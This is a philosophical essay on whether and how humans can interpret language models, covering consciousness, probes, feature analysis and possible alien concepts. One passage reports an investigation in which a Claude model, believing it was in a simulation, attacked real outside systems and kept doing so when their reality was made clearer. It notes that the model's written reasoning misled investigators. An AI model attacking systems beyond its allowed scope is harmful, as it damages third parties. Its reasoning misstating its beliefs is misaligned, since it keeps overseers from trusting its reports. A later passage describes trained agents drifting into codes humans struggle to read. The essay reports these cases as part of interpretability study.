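Nobody knows whether language models have any experience, so it would be a mistake to treat them as an example of very different experience. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that researchers cannot currently answer this question because they have no agreed theory of consciousness, even for humans. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they learned to talk about experience from people who have it, and their developers then trained them further in how to answer. For example, models asked how they write have claimed to read a passage aloud to check how it flows. Comșa accepts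 that AI systems might have a form of consciousness completely unfamiliar to us, but concludes that the only reasonable position for now is to leave the question open.

An interpreter can also leave that question open. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which function like beliefs and desires but need not belong to a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers suggests that researchers could build a "thought log" that lists such states in an AI system as they occur. For a chess program, one entry might record the goal of winning, and the next the 80% chance the program gives a certain queen move of achieving it.

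The log would have to record more than which concepts are active. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log would also have to record whether the system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or something to bring about.

Researchers can already do a little of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained small programs called probes to identify the board position from the network's internal activity. One probe could detect whether there was a black piece on a particular square. This might have been only a correlation, so the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece. The network then made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. The researchers had learned what the internal state represented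 from the board positions that accompanied it and the moves it led to, much as the interpreter at the grain shed worked out what "vesh" meant.

A model's words are easier to read than its internal activity, but they can mislead. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into security tests of its Claude models. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet.

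Claude attacked real systems, and making it clearer that they were real did not reliably stop the attacks. This is evidence against the obvious interpretation, that Claude attacked the systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic revised its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. So although Claude used ordinary English, the investigators still had to change its circumstances and see what it did, as they would have with an octopus.

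*Uncharted waters* describes a related difficulty, which Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem. Animals usually have no reason to imitate human behaviour, but developers often design AI systems to respond like humans. A sad remark from a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of sadness than a dog's whimper is of distress.

We understand language models as well as we do because they learned from human writing. Defenders of the original objection can say that this confirms it, and models cannot show that we could interpret a being with which we shared nothing. But they do show that an interpreter can make some progress without shared needs, a similar kind of body or close kinship, and without knowing whether the system has any experience.

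Minai thinks this progress will not lead to agreement about values. Minai argues that advanced AI agents will be able to perceive and do such different things from us that they, like other animals, will typically share no framework with us for agreeing on values. The comparison with animals also gives some reason for optimism about interpretation, because a farmer knows that a fox wants the chickens even though the two will never agree about values.

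### Concepts without a translation

Language models might also have concepts that we lack. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs and desires. In a more speculative chapter, they ask whether AI systems could also have "alien content", meaning that they represent things humans cannot think or say.

In one of their examples, people in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else. It identifies a crucial factor and points to several instances, including some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case we would not know what sort of thing to look for.

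This would be a very limited failure of interpretation. The researchers would know that the system was sorting things by whether they shorten lives, and they might learn the category from more examples. A harder case would be an AI system that draws maps and keeps improving its methods until its maps mix distance with time and politics in ways we could not follow. We would then have trouble recognising them as maps, let alone saying what they showed.

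Cappelen and Dever use such cases against the followers of Quine and Davidson, who might say that we can always find a translation. Even if we could tell that a system was acting intelligently on beliefs and desires, we might find that none of our categories matched its own. Or the system might have no beliefs or desires, which would leave us with nothing to start from.

They also suggest two ways of communicating without a translation. One, which they call "bridging", is to find something in our own language that does a similar job. They compare this to the relation between "ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it. The two differ in meaning, but someone who treats one as the other will usually have no trouble.

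"Integration" is more ambitious, because it means learning to use the alien concept ourselves. Defining "gloobish" as "whatever makes the system's red light flash" is easy but teaches us nothing about what the system has detected. To mean what the system means by "gloobish", we would have to connect our use of the word to the system's in the right way, and Cappelen and Dever admit that we may not know how to do this.

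They mention, as possible evidence of alien content, a study in which GPT-4 tried to describe what activates each neuron (a single unit of the network) in the much older model GPT-2 XL. Its best description of one neuron was that it had something to do with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of a neuron's behaviour. Perhaps some of the neurons represent things for which humans have no concept.

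A less exotic explanation is that a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts, so a single neuron may be the wrong thing to look at. Chalmers describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to separate the mixed activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of simpler features. Just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself did the judging. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. The features without a recognisable meaning could be alien concepts, noise, or ordinary concepts that Claude failed to recognise.

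Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that we haven't learned yet from "alien concepts", which no explanation could make understandable to us. They propose a conjecture that implies alien concepts would be little obstacle to understanding a system like a language model. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, it is that we can understand most of it.

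They offer no argument that either form is true, and invite others to make the conjecture precise and prove it. They compare it to the result that any general-purpose computer can carry out the steps of any other. The comparison is suggestive, but carrying out steps is different from understanding them. A clerk with enough paper and time could do every multiplication in a language model by hand without understanding what the model was talking about.

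### Counting what we cannot describe

Pierucci and colleagues defend the opposite possibility. They use "xeno-representation" to mean a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Their first argument is about how many distinctions there could be.

Pierucci and colleagues count every set of a network's possible internal states as a property of the network. If a network has only three states, A, B and C, then being in A is one property and being in either B or C is another. There are eight such sets, including the empty one. In general, a network with N states has 2^N properties. Nobody could describe all the properties of a network with just 300 states, because there are about 2 × 10^90 of them, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

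The argument is stronger if each neuron's activity can be any number, including those with endless decimals, because there are then infinitely many states. One can put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest, but Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every set of states. Some properties therefore have no description in any language. Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so each property of a real network has a description in principle, but it may be just an impossibly long list of states.

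This shows that indescribable properties exist, but not that any model uses one. The same reasoning applies to a cup of tea whose temperature can be any number within some range. There are more sets of possible temperatures than descriptions, but this does not make tea hard to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept the point, saying that most such sets are arbitrary and that whether trained models use any we cannot express is an empirical question.

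They propose answering it by looking for a representation inside a model that passes three tests. Researchers must be able to find it reliably in different contexts. Changing it must change what the model does. And attempts to say what it means must keep giving weak or inconsistent answers, even though the representation is stable.

All the examples are hypothetical. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might describe all four as involving surprise, but the model might be tracking something more exact that "surprise" describes only roughly.

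The third test is the weakest, because a failure to find a description may show only that nobody has thought of the right one yet. Pierucci and colleagues allow that a candidate could later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. They also point out a bias in the other direction, since the familiar concepts that researchers have mostly found in models are also mostly what they looked for. Yovel similarly used familiar categories when he sorted bats' squeaks into feeding, sleeping and mating.

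There is better evidence that AI systems can develop ways of communicating that people find hard to follow. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which Kottur and colleagues found that agents trained together on a task could reach near-perfect scores with a code that made little sense to humans. They cite another in which agents that began with human language drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at the task. But a code that is hard to read may still express ordinary concepts, as when two card players agree to signal "I have the ace" by scratching an ear.

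Suppose researchers find a xeno-representation, X. They could learn that a model refuses more requests when X is active, and use this to predict refusals. But they would not have interpreted those refusals, because X does not explain them in terms of anything the model believed or wanted. They could still interpret the rest of the model's behaviour, unless X affected nearly all of it.

Even a model full of such representations would not show that strange experience makes a being uninterpretable, because the model might have no experience at all. It might still connect a broken promise with an avoided chord in a way that no human could grasp. Pierucci and colleagues mention Nagel's bat as an analogy, but say that their own argument is about representation. A bat may have few concepts that we lack, even if it has experiences that we cannot imagine.
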